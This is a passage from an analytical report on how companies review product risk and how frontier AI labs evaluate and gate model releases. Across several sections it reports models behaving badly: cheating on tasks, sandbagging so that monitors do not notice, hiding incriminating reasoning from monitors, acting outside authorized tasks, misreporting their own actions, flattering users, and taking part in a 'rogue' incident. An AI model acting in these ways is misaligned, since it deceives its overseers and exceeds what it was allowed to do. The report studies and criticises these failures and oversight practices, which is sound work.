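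Zvika Krieger, who was Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that privacy is "not what they are primarily evaluated on." Meta judged product teams partly on how quickly they launched. Krieger said that earlier self-assessments had sometimes become box-checking exercises that missed significant risks. He also thought that automation could streamline some reviews. He left before the new system arrived, so his account is better evidence of Meta's incentives than of the system's performance. A former executive, who spoke anonymously for fear of retaliation, made the economic argument almost word for word: "Negative externalities of product changes are less likely to be prevented."

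### Meta's defense

Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions," that people would still handle "novel and complex issues," and that it audited automated decisions. The documents showed that Meta was considering automated reviews for AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. This gave some reason to doubt that automation would stay limited to low-risk decisions, though Meta might not extend it to those areas.

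In June 2025 Rob Sherman, who led privacy compliance and AI policy at Meta, described the tool differently in a post. According to CPO Magazine, he said it flagged the legal and policy requirements for a product and played no part in decisions about risk. This might be compatible with the instant decision promised on the slide, if the tool only matched a project to rules that people had already written. But somebody would still have had to judge whether any remaining risk was acceptable, and according to The Information that was now the product team.

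The volume of work is the strongest argument on Meta's side. Its *Privacy progress update* puts the average at 1,800 products, features and data practices a month. If the company automated 90% of those, its experts would have about 180 left and could spend ten times as long on each. Many of the other 1,620 are probably routine, and an automated system can apply a rule about deleting data the same way every time. Katie Harbath, who spent ten years on public policy at Facebook, told NPR that a company wanting both speed and quality would need more AI, but that people had to check it.

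The argument depends on sorting the cases correctly. If the system wrongly passed 1% of those 1,620 projects, about 16 mistakes would get through every month, and a later audit might catch them only after users had the product. An audit is a reasonable safeguard for a setting that Meta can switch back, but a weaker one for a leak of private information.

EPIC, an American privacy advocacy group, argued in September 2025 that AI cannot accurately assess risks that arise from how people use a technology, because doing so takes expertise from several disciplines. It pointed to Meta's chatbots, which had held sexual conversations with minors until news reports led the company to change its rules. That example also shows a weakness in the case for central review. Reuters had reported that Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist approved the chatbot guidelines, so review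 from outside the product team had not stopped them.

### What has happened since

In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organization. The New York Times put the number at more than 100, and most of the people affected reviewed projects for privacy and integrity risks, according to The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025). AI would review low-risk updates first and human auditors would check them later, while people would continue to review "high or novel risk" products. Protti wrote in a memo that automation had produced more accurate and reliable results, and "we don't need as many roles in some areas as we once did," as quoted in Shibu's *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (2025). Press reports gave another likely motive, executives' frustration with a risk team that slowed product development. Both motives may be real, but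 the second is a reason to want independent figures on whether automation improved the results.

*How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (Protti, 2026), published that March, was the company's fullest defense of the new system. In most cases AI now does a "first pass" and experts check it for accuracy. The system also scans proposals and code while engineers are still writing them, and it fills in forms that used to take experts hours. It is better to find a problem at that stage than in a review just before launch, when a team has already promised a date and will resist any change. Protti described the goal as a culture in which manual processes are "the fallback — not the default."

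This account gives experts a larger role than the one Allyn and Bond described, but it does not make clear how closely those experts check an ordinary case. Protti does not report how often auditors overturn an automated decision, or how often a product team asks for a human review it could have avoided. Both figures would help outsiders judge the system.

Meta has also changed what it rewards, which directly addresses Krieger's complaint. It now describes privacy as "a core component of performance evaluation" for its engineering teams. It places privacy specialists inside product groups, and twice a year product teams spend an average of six to eight weeks planning privacy work. By Holmström and Milgrom's reasoning, these changes should help most with things Meta can count, such as whether a team deletes data on time. They should help less with an unexpected harm to teenagers, because a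 manager cannot easily tell an engineer who searched hard and found no problem from one who never looked.

The pressure on reviewers has grown, at least in the related field of code review, where engineers check one another's software changes. Nagappan (2026) reported in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* that the number of changes per developer had risen 51% in a year, mostly because of AI agents, and that a smaller share of changes received a timely review. Meta responded with RADAR, which scores the risk of each change, checks the safer ones automatically and puts them into use if they pass. It had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and put over 331,000 into use. Changes reviewed by RADAR were reversed at one-third the rate of other changes and caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate.

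These results are encouraging for automated review of routine work. But RADAR is designed to handle changes that looked safe from the start, so the comparison cannot show that it reviews better than a person would. The company's own engineers can also usually detect production incidents, whereas these figures would not reveal harm to users from a feature that runs perfectly.

Another approach takes the choice away from the product team. *PrivacyLib* (Nagabhairava, Roth and colleagues, 2026) describes shared software that applies privacy rules when programs access Meta's data, so that a requirement still holds as the data moves between systems. A product team can then build quickly without remembering every rule. The method suits requirements that somebody can write precisely, such as a ban on using certain data for advertising, but a team cannot easily use it to judge whether a new chatbot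 will be bad for lonely teenagers.

The largest settlement over harm to young users came in August 2026, when Meta resolved a lawsuit that states had filed in 2023. The states alleged that features of Instagram and Facebook drove compulsive use by children and teenagers, and that the company misled the public about the risks. Meta agreed to pay up to $17 billion over ten years, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). A federal judge signed the judgment on August 26, PPC Land (2026) reported.

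The settlement shows how late the cost of a product decision can reach a company, though it isn't evidence that the 2025 changes to risk review failed, because the lawsuit predates them. Even the maximum payment would average about $1.7 billion a year, less than 1% of the $201 billion in revenue that PBS reported for 2025. Many of the people who designed the disputed features have probably moved to other teams or left. A payment of that size may change the board's priorities at Meta, but it will hardly affect an engineer deciding whether to request a manual review.

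The settlement also requires Meta to accept an independent auditor with broad access to information and the right to take concerns straight to the attorneys general. The auditor checks compliance with the settlement, not every launch. Meta is also contesting who oversees its privacy obligations under an older $5 billion settlement. Its lawyer told a federal judge in Washington that the court, not the FTC, has exclusive jurisdiction over that settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*.

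## Shorter release cycles and the time left for evaluations

Meta's risk reviewers handled a very large number of projects. A frontier lab releases far fewer models, but each takes much longer to test, and evaluators may still be working on one when the next arrives. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, then GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra by early September. Anthropic published system cards so often that at least one regular reader began to skip parts of them. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a June 2026 review of a 319-page card, passes over whatever had changed little since the previous three cards.

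### One review team and a growing queue

Suppose, as an illustration, that one central team evaluates every model at a lab. A review takes ten days on average, so the team could finish three in a 30-day month if it never ran out of work. Requests arrive at random, and some reviews take much longer than others. Let μ be the number of reviews the team can finish in a month and λ the number of launches that need one. A standard result from queueing theory gives the average time, in months, between a request and a finished review:

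W = 1/(μ − λ)

At two launches a month, W is 1/(3 − 2) months, or 30 days. The model spends ten of those days in testing and the other 20 waiting. At 2.7 launches a month, W is 1/0.3 months, or 100 days, and 90 of them are waiting. Launches have risen by about a third, but the time per launch has more than tripled. The team works as fast as before but has much less spare time to catch up after a difficult review. At three launches a month, the backlog would keep growing.

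For a team this busy, small changes in review length have a large effect on the total time per launch. If automation cuts the average review from ten days to eight, the average time per launch, including the wait, falls from 100 days to about 29. If the evaluators instead add a day to the original ten, the long-run average rises to about three years. Evaluators under this pressure will find it hard to ask for another day, even with good reason. A second team sharing the same queue would bring the average down to less than 13 days, if the lab could find the specialists.

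Real labs can partly avoid this. A lab that set its launch dates well in advance and spaced them evenly would have much shorter queues, and managers can let an urgent model jump ahead. (OpenAI's lack of a quarterly roadmap, which French-Owen described, makes random arrivals somewhat more realistic.) More importantly, few companies would let a finished model wait 100 days. They are more likely to keep the launch date and shorten the tests.

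### Which parts of an evaluation automation can speed up

More computing power helps most with tests that a computer can both run and score. A lab can put thousands of questions to a model at once or have other models attack it overnight. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes running the model through a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, which no team of people could have read through in the time.

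Expert probing is much slower. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how specialists worked through their own biological scenarios with a version of GPT-5 that would answer any request, then judged how much its advice would help a novice. Somebody has to find these specialists, give them secure access and allow them time to work. When OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss, it asked outsiders to review its methods for estimating worst-case misuse. The review took several weeks and led to changes in the final procedure. Experts can also notice problems that don't show up in scores, as some did before OpenAI released the overly flattering GPT-4o update that it withdrew in 2025.

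Trials with human participants also take a minimum amount of time. A study comparing people who use a model with people who do not has to recruit both groups, and if the task is laboratory work, it has to allow days for cells to grow.

Interpreting odd results may be the hardest part of an evaluation to speed up. In June 2026 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon," the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400, if those attempts were left out. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It relied partly on other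 scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far beyond its rivals. Even with more test runs, someone would still have had to decide what counted as cheating and whether the instructions had encouraged it.

The steps that automation doesn't speed up limit how much time it can save. If a 20-day evaluation consists of 12 days of computer tests followed by eight days of human work, running the tests ten times faster shortens it to about nine days. More computing power can't bring it below eight days.

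### GPT-4o in 2024

GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework. The company's leaders had set a launch date in May 2024, and OpenAI invited staff to a launch party before the testing began. Testers squeezed the evaluations into a single week despite complaints from employees, and one anonymous source said, "We basically failed at the process," according to a Washington Post investigation that the Sun Journal reprinted.

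A member of the preparedness team, also anonymous, replied that a week had been enough to complete the tests but conceded that the timing was "squeezed." Anticipating the short schedule, the team had agreed with company leaders in April that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version the team had already tested. It held dry runs and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the internal advisory group that there would be little time to analyze the results. A spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process" and would allow more time in future.

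The fallback plan was a safeguard because it let evaluators reject the new version without canceling the launch. Preparation also saved time on the tests, but it helped the advisory group less, since the group still had to absorb the results in a hurry.

Testing also took place outside that week. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, the company's outside testers started in early March, more than two months before launch, and continued until late June. They did part of their work after the public had the model.

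### From months to days in 2025

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its latest models, down from several months. The report drew on eight people familiar with the testing, according to a passage quoted in *Need Longer AI Testing Time* (Goldbach, 2025). Testers had six months for GPT-4 but only days for o3, according to The Decoder's summary of the report, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025) reports that GPT-4's testers found some worrying capabilities only after two months, so a few days of the same work would have missed them.

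The sources also questioned what OpenAI was testing. The company had promised to estimate the potential for misuse by giving models extra training on specialist data, but it had done this only with older, less capable models. Some testers received checkpoints, intermediate versions of a model that the company then develops further. A former technical employee called this bad practice.

OpenAI replied that those checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also pointed out that nobody had set a standard for how much extra training such tests should involve.

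The contrast with GPT-4 fairly described the change since 2023, but not every tester was limited to "days." METR had access to o3 and a smaller related model for 15 days by OpenAI's count, and three weeks by METR's. METR still thought more effort would probably have produced higher scores. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time* quotes METR's warning that testing before release is "not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself."

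Competition can affect the standard a model has to meet as well as the time for testing it. That same month, OpenAI revised its framework to let it "adjust" its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar protections, according to *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025). OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would publicly acknowledge any adjustment.

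### Late system cards

Outsiders usually learn about a lab's tests from the system card, and in 2025 labs published several cards late or not at all. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March and published a card about three weeks later, which critics said lacked detail. Google said it had already tested the model for safety and had planned to publish the card when the model left the experimental stage, but members of the public were already using the experimental version.

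xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its card about six weeks later. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticized the delay. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI had also released GPT-4.1 that April without a safety report, an omission that *Lab Behavior & Industry* lists alongside the shorter tests. It argued that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and did not need one.

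When a model card comes out late, the evaluations may still have been finished on time. Staff may have left the writing until after launch, as one would expect if their managers reward the launch and not the document. But the delay leaves early users without evidence, and it removes a deadline that might have made the team review its results again.

### The 2026 memo

In July 2026, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that the company was training models much faster and that "release cycles have come down greatly," according to WIRED. He added that OpenAI had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before." His remarks are stronger evidence about the pace than the anonymous accounts of 2025, because he was a senior executive describing his own company to people who could have contradicted him, but they do not establish how long the tests took.

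The memo's remedy was to move the safety teams under a research leader and give them what Chen called "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches, as quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. Earlier involvement could ease some of the pressure in the last weeks before a launch, because evaluators could design their tests while the model was still training. Gizmodo suggested, on a generous reading, that a sensible test procedure in a young industry may soon become an unnecessary bottleneck. It found no direct evidence that OpenAI was dropping safety procedures to launch sooner.

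OpenAI also slowed down that summer. In August it said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and was keeping its largest planned run on hold. It delayed GPT-6 Astra over the model's cyber capabilities, according to The Next Web (2026). These delays followed the Hugging Face incident and evidence of a specific danger. Those reasons are easier to defend in a launch meeting than a general wish for more time.

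### How much time outside testers get

The best public record of testing times, miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, covers outside testers' access to models. It draws mostly on system cards and evaluators' reports. An AI model did much of the research, and miclchen checked only some of it. Labs also often do not disclose how much time they gave testers. The table shows some of the list's entries, plus one later case.

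| Model | Launch | Outside tester | Time before launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | 15 days to 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 4 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 7 days or less |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
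| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | None |

The time OpenAI gave METR rose across the first four models, including after the Financial Times story, and then fell with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. For Google DeepMind, the list has only "a number of weeks" for a model from early 2024.

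Most of these periods are much shorter than the 20 business days that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives as an appropriate minimum for most evaluations. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that testers with three weeks or less can often find only obvious weaknesses. They rarely have time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. The paper acknowledges that longer access takes up lab employees' time and can delay a release. The model may also change so much in 20 days that the results no longer describe the version released to the public.

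Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 less than two weeks before the launch. It decided that the experiments it needed would take too long to develop, and gave no formal assessment.

Fixing a problem and checking the fix also take time. Before the GPT-5.5 launch, the UK government's AI Security Institute found a general way past the model's cyber safeguards after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the weakness, and its other outside testers confirmed that the final version blocked the serious attacks they had verified. But the institute could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

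People familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the institute got no access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. The Cabinet Office replied that it still works closely with Anthropic (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). Anthropic restricts the model to selected American organizations because others could misuse its cyber and biological abilities. This risk does not fully explain why Anthropic withheld the model from the institute, since it had restricted Mythos 5 in a similar way and still let the institute test it.

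As of late 2026, outsiders' access ranges from none to a few weeks. The length of the labs' own testing is harder to measure. OpenAI released Astra on September 3, which was 27 days after it first found that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. This suggests that OpenAI spent several weeks working on the most serious risk, but it had already delayed this launch, and other models may get less time.

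Outside testers also depend on labs for permission to publish. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR changed none of its conclusions, but OpenAI had the legal right to block any that depended on confidential information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight." OpenAI says it reviews such reports for confidentiality and accuracy, and never makes payment depend on the results.

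The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. Both companies are expanding their work with outside evaluators, though there are doubts about the science and the evaluators' independence, according to *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026). *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes an early trial in March 2026, in which one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several previously unknown weaknesses. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organization, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident but could not query the model involved.

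Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives a good reason for the change. The Hugging Face incident happened long before any final checkpoint existed, so even an unhurried test just before release could not have prevented it. But evaluators still depend heavily on the lab. In December, Apollo said that OpenAI had narrowed a four-month pilot, which might leave Apollo unable to reach a definite finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

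### Whether automation has made up for lost time

Automated testing has improved a lot since Heidecke cited it in 2025. In June 2026, OpenAI published a method for testing an unreleased model by replaying 1.3 million past conversations with identifying details removed. According to ngloverr in *OpenAI's Deployment Simulation*, this catches changes in behavior that invented questions might miss, and models rarely identify it as a test. The method should work best for ordinary chat, because old conversations are a weaker guide to what people will ask of a model with new abilities.

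Outside testers use automation too. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR had an AI system review GPT-5's written reasoning. The review uncovered many cases of cheating and helped METR judge that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. METR had three weeks and would have struggled to read all of that reasoning by hand. At OpenAI in 2026, however, the investigators of the Hugging Face incident had to give much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

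Automated tests can also miss new kinds of failure. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that existing evaluations had not caught. OpenAI paused access and used what it had learned to write new tests. Those tests will make the next evaluation faster and better, but OpenAI only knew what to test for after people had used the model.

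There is also a risk that models learn to pass evaluations without being safe. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, when told to evade monitoring, could deliberately do badly on a test without the monitors noticing. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught GPT-5.6 Sol's obvious misbehavior, and said it might worry more about a later model that seemed much better behaved. Determining whether such a model has improved or has learned to hide its misbehavior requires close access to the lab's systems, which a faster test cannot replace.

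Judging by the public evidence, automation has made up for lost time in routine testing but not in other kinds of testing. A firmer answer would require a lab to evaluate the same model twice, once with a short automated evaluation and once with a long one involving outside experts, and publish what each missed.

Some people would rather set the testing time in advance. Dario Amodei has proposed that labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for their own AI research, and Anthropic has committed to 14 days. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a legal minimum that would start at ten days and could rise to 90, because more capable models may have problems that take longer to find. The waiting period would start when the lab registered the exact version of the model with an auditor, so the lab could not switch to a different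 version at the end.

Waiting before each new model may slow AI progress less than expected, because researchers could keep working with the previous model, which is usually only slightly worse. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a forecasting model of AI progress to estimate that a 60-day wait before each new model would delay superintelligence by about four months in total, and a 14-day wait by 37 days.

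## Who can stop a release

A waiting period gives evaluators more time, but it helps only if someone can act on what they find. The leading labs have all promised, in some form, to hold back a model that is too dangerous. Whether they keep that promise in a busy launch week depends largely on who decides and what happens when the evidence is unclear.

### What makes a release gate binding

A lab should set the risk threshold for stopping a release before it sees the test results. Otherwise, people who have already announced a launch date will decide how much danger is acceptable, and a bad score can start to look like a flaw in the test. The decision to stop a release should also belong to someone whose bonus and reputation do not depend on the launch. The chief executive does not meet that condition, and few others inside a company fully do.

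The default decision also matters, because many evaluations give no clear answer. Suppose that out of 100 models, tests show that 60 are safe and 10 are dangerous, but are inconclusive for the other 30. A rule that blocks only models shown to be dangerous will hold back 10. With the same tests and the same definition of danger, a rule that requires evidence of safety will also hold back the 30 uncertain models until someone resolves the doubts.

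Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" for biological risks when it explained why it had rewritten its safety framework. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

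A gate also needs a record of exceptions, so that people outside the decision can see whether breaking the rule has become normal. Anthropic (2026) still publishes a list from October 2024 of four ways in which it had, or may have, fallen short of its own policy. In one case it finished a round of evaluations three days late. In another, some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk, and it extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six because the shorter one had led to rushed work. Publishing the lapse made it possible for skeptics to object that the company missed a deadline and then relaxed it.

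### How three labs decide

OpenAI still uses its Preparedness Framework to make decisions, and OpenAI (2026) called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders from several departments, advises management. The board's Safety and Security Committee can delay a release until the company resolves any safety concerns, according to OpenAI (2025). If the committee does not act, management's approval is enough for the release to go ahead.

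At Anthropic, the chief executive shares the final decision with the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the company's safety framework. The officer must also approve relevant decisions to develop or deploy models. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the officer approve a "risk report" every three to six months and send it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the outside body that helps choose the board. The reports don't coincide with launches, but Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model.

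That same officer proposes changes to the policy, interprets it when it is unclear, and receives reports that someone has broken it. Anthropic has added some protection against mistakes or abuse. Staff can report a breach anonymously, and they can take it to an executive who does not work under the officer. A complaint about the officer's own conduct must reach a board member. At least 200 employees also see the full risk report, which gives many people who know the systems a chance to notice a misleading account.

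Google DeepMind relies on committees. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" and sets earlier alert thresholds to give the company time to prepare before a model becomes dangerous. If a model reaches a critical level, staff must write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. A corporate governance body must find the argument adequate before general release. The February 2025 version gave three councils, all inside Google, as examples of such a body.

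| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | A governance body inside Google |
| What they must conclude | Safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm | Benefits justify the risks | The safety case is adequate |
| Who else can intervene | The board and its safety committee | The board, and in some cases the trust | No outside approver named |

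Google DeepMind has the clearest default, since a model at a critical level cannot go on general release without an adequate safety case. It is less clear who would reject a safety case. Anthropic has a named officer, whom employees and journalists can at least hold responsible. None of the three companies gives its evaluators a veto.

### The joint safety board and GPT-4

Before it had a safety framework, OpenAI already shared a Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft, its largest investor. The board's job was to review major models before release. In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India in 2022 without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed it.

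Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter who wrote a 2025 book about Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described two further episodes. By her account, Altman told OpenAI's directors in late 2022 that the joint board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for proof and found that it had approved only one. Altman later told Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that the legal department had said GPT-4 Turbo did not need the joint board's review. When Murati checked, the company's top lawyer denied saying this.

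These stories are relevant to the dispute in which the directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, and people on both sides had reason to remember events selectively. Microsoft's admission is stronger evidence because it hurt Microsoft.

The joint board could refuse to approve a model, but Microsoft already had the model and could start a test without showing anyone an approval. OpenAI's directors had no record of approvals to check either, since Toner had to ask. The GPT-4 Turbo episode points to another weakness. A review can stop a release only if someone decides that the product needs one, and a person who wants to launch can argue that the change is too small to require it.

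### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT excessively flattering and agreeable, even when users described bad ideas or troubling beliefs. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days, and in May it published a review of what had gone wrong.

OpenAI seems to have followed every step of its release process this time. The automated evaluations looked good, and so did a trial of the new version with a small group of users. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. But none of OpenAI's launch tests measured flattery, so it had to weigh good results against a few people's impressions. It released the model, and later called this the wrong decision.

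The trial with users was also poorly suited to catching this problem. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, which probably made it more likely to flatter users. It then treated users' approval in the trial as a reason to launch. People tend to like flattery, at least for a short time, so a flattering model was likely to do well in the trial.

The Preparedness Framework covers only severe harms, such as attacks with biological weapons, so it did not help. After its review, OpenAI changed its ordinary launch process. The company said it would formally approve a model's behavior before each launch and would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality as reasons to stop one. It also promised to block launches based on testers' impressions, even when the measurements looked good, and to add a test phase for volunteers.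 These commitments gave experts a better chance of delaying a release over a concern they could not yet prove. There is no public record of how often they have succeeded.

### How OpenAI delayed Astra

OpenAI had also delayed models. In July 2025 Altman postponed the company's open-weight model about a week before its planned launch for more safety tests, as The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) reported. "This one can't be deprecated," said Aidan Clark, who led research on it. OpenAI had withdrawn the flattering update after release but could not do the same with this model, so it had a strong reason to be more careful. It released the model the following month.

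The delays in the summer of 2026 were much more costly. OpenAI slowed work on its Astra model in early August. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this could be the first time a frontier lab had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risk. A White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration.

OpenAI's two-week training pause that summer was the first time it had paused parts of its AI development over safety, according to Fortune (2026). The company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically," though the incident had made the work more urgent. Commercial pressure was high. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing for expected stock market listings, and that Anthropic had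 insisted days earlier that it did not need to slow down.

OpenAI restarted its largest paused training run on August 28. Six days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra, with tighter limits on who could use its most advanced cyber abilities. OpenAI based its decision partly on comparisons with GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests that tried to trick the models into helping with forbidden cyber requests, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests and Sol refused 59%. In tests of whether a model would target systems outside its assigned task, Sol did so 56% of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did.

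These large improvements show that Astra is safer than Sol in those tests, but OpenAI itself judged whether it was safe enough. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also disclosed that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, which monitors read to detect misbehavior. OpenAI released the model anyway, on the grounds that it was less likely to break security rules in the first place. That could be a sensible tradeoff, but the Preparedness Framework sets no limit on how far this kind of visibility may fall, so managers had to decide when the model was already finished and awaiting release.

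OpenAI also required Astra to pass the company's alignment evaluation before internal use, which could stop a dangerous model before a launch date creates pressure to approve it.

### Why OpenAI canceled GPT-6.1 Astra

In the clearest refusal, OpenAI confirmed on September 28 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had expected to use in ChatGPT and Codex in October (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). One tested whether the model stayed within its authorized tasks, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done.

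As with the GPT-4o decision seventeen months earlier, the model had a behavioral problem that did not depend on a dangerous new ability. In 2025 OpenAI had only testers' impressions to set against good results, but in 2026 it had measurements of the problem, and a named safety leader explained the decision in public. Measuring bad behavior seems to have made it easier to refuse a launch, as Holmström and Milgrom's account of what employers can reward would suggest.

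OpenAI also had much less to lose by canceling this release than it would by canceling a new generation. The release was a modest upgrade, and customers already had a very capable model in GPT-6 Astra, which had been on sale for less than a month. The case is good evidence that safety staff can stop a release at OpenAI, but weaker evidence that they could stop one the company badly needed.

### Had OpenAI already crossed its own limit?

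OpenAI called Astra its first Critical model, but several experts thought an earlier one had already reached that level. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

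After the Hugging Face incident in July, Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, said it looked "awfully like" one of the models involved had met this definition. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, also thought it had, on a plain reading. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, asked OpenAI whether the definition had been met. A spokesperson did not answer directly, but called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report.

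Johnson also explained how OpenAI might disagree. One part of the definition requires a model to exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels," and the incident may not have involved the most severe kind. But a model can also qualify through the other part, which covers new attack strategies. OpenAI had classified GPT-5.6 Sol as High, one level below Critical. It later deactivated the other, unreleased model that played a key role in the incident, according to Fortune (2026). When OpenAI named Astra as the first Critical model, it implied that neither of these two models had qualified, but it did not explain why.

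The timing of the Astra decisions raises a similar problem. OpenAI took more than three weeks to confirm its first suspicion that the model was Critical. During those weeks, it acknowledged pausing a significant number of Astra workloads and letting others continue under stricter controls. By the time it formally classified Astra as Critical, it had also decided that its safeguards were good enough. On OpenAI's reading, the rule requiring a full halt therefore never applied.

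OpenAI probably acted more cautiously than that reading required, since it slowed down before it was sure. But the rule does not establish what the company must do while it suspects that a model is Critical, and a lab under more pressure could keep training during those weeks. A stricter rule would require a halt as soon as evaluators could no longer rule out the Critical level.

In February 2026, safety experts argued that OpenAI had failed to add required protections against misaligned behavior when it used GPT-5.3-Codex internally. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity. OpenAI replied that the protections applied only "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for extended periods, which the model had not shown. In the framework's table, that phrase appears in the description of the risk, but the list of required safeguards beside it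 has no such condition. OpenAI's interpretation is possible, but the document supports the critics at least as well. OpenAI could rely on its own reading because there was no independent interpreter.

### What happened to Anthropic's commitment to pause

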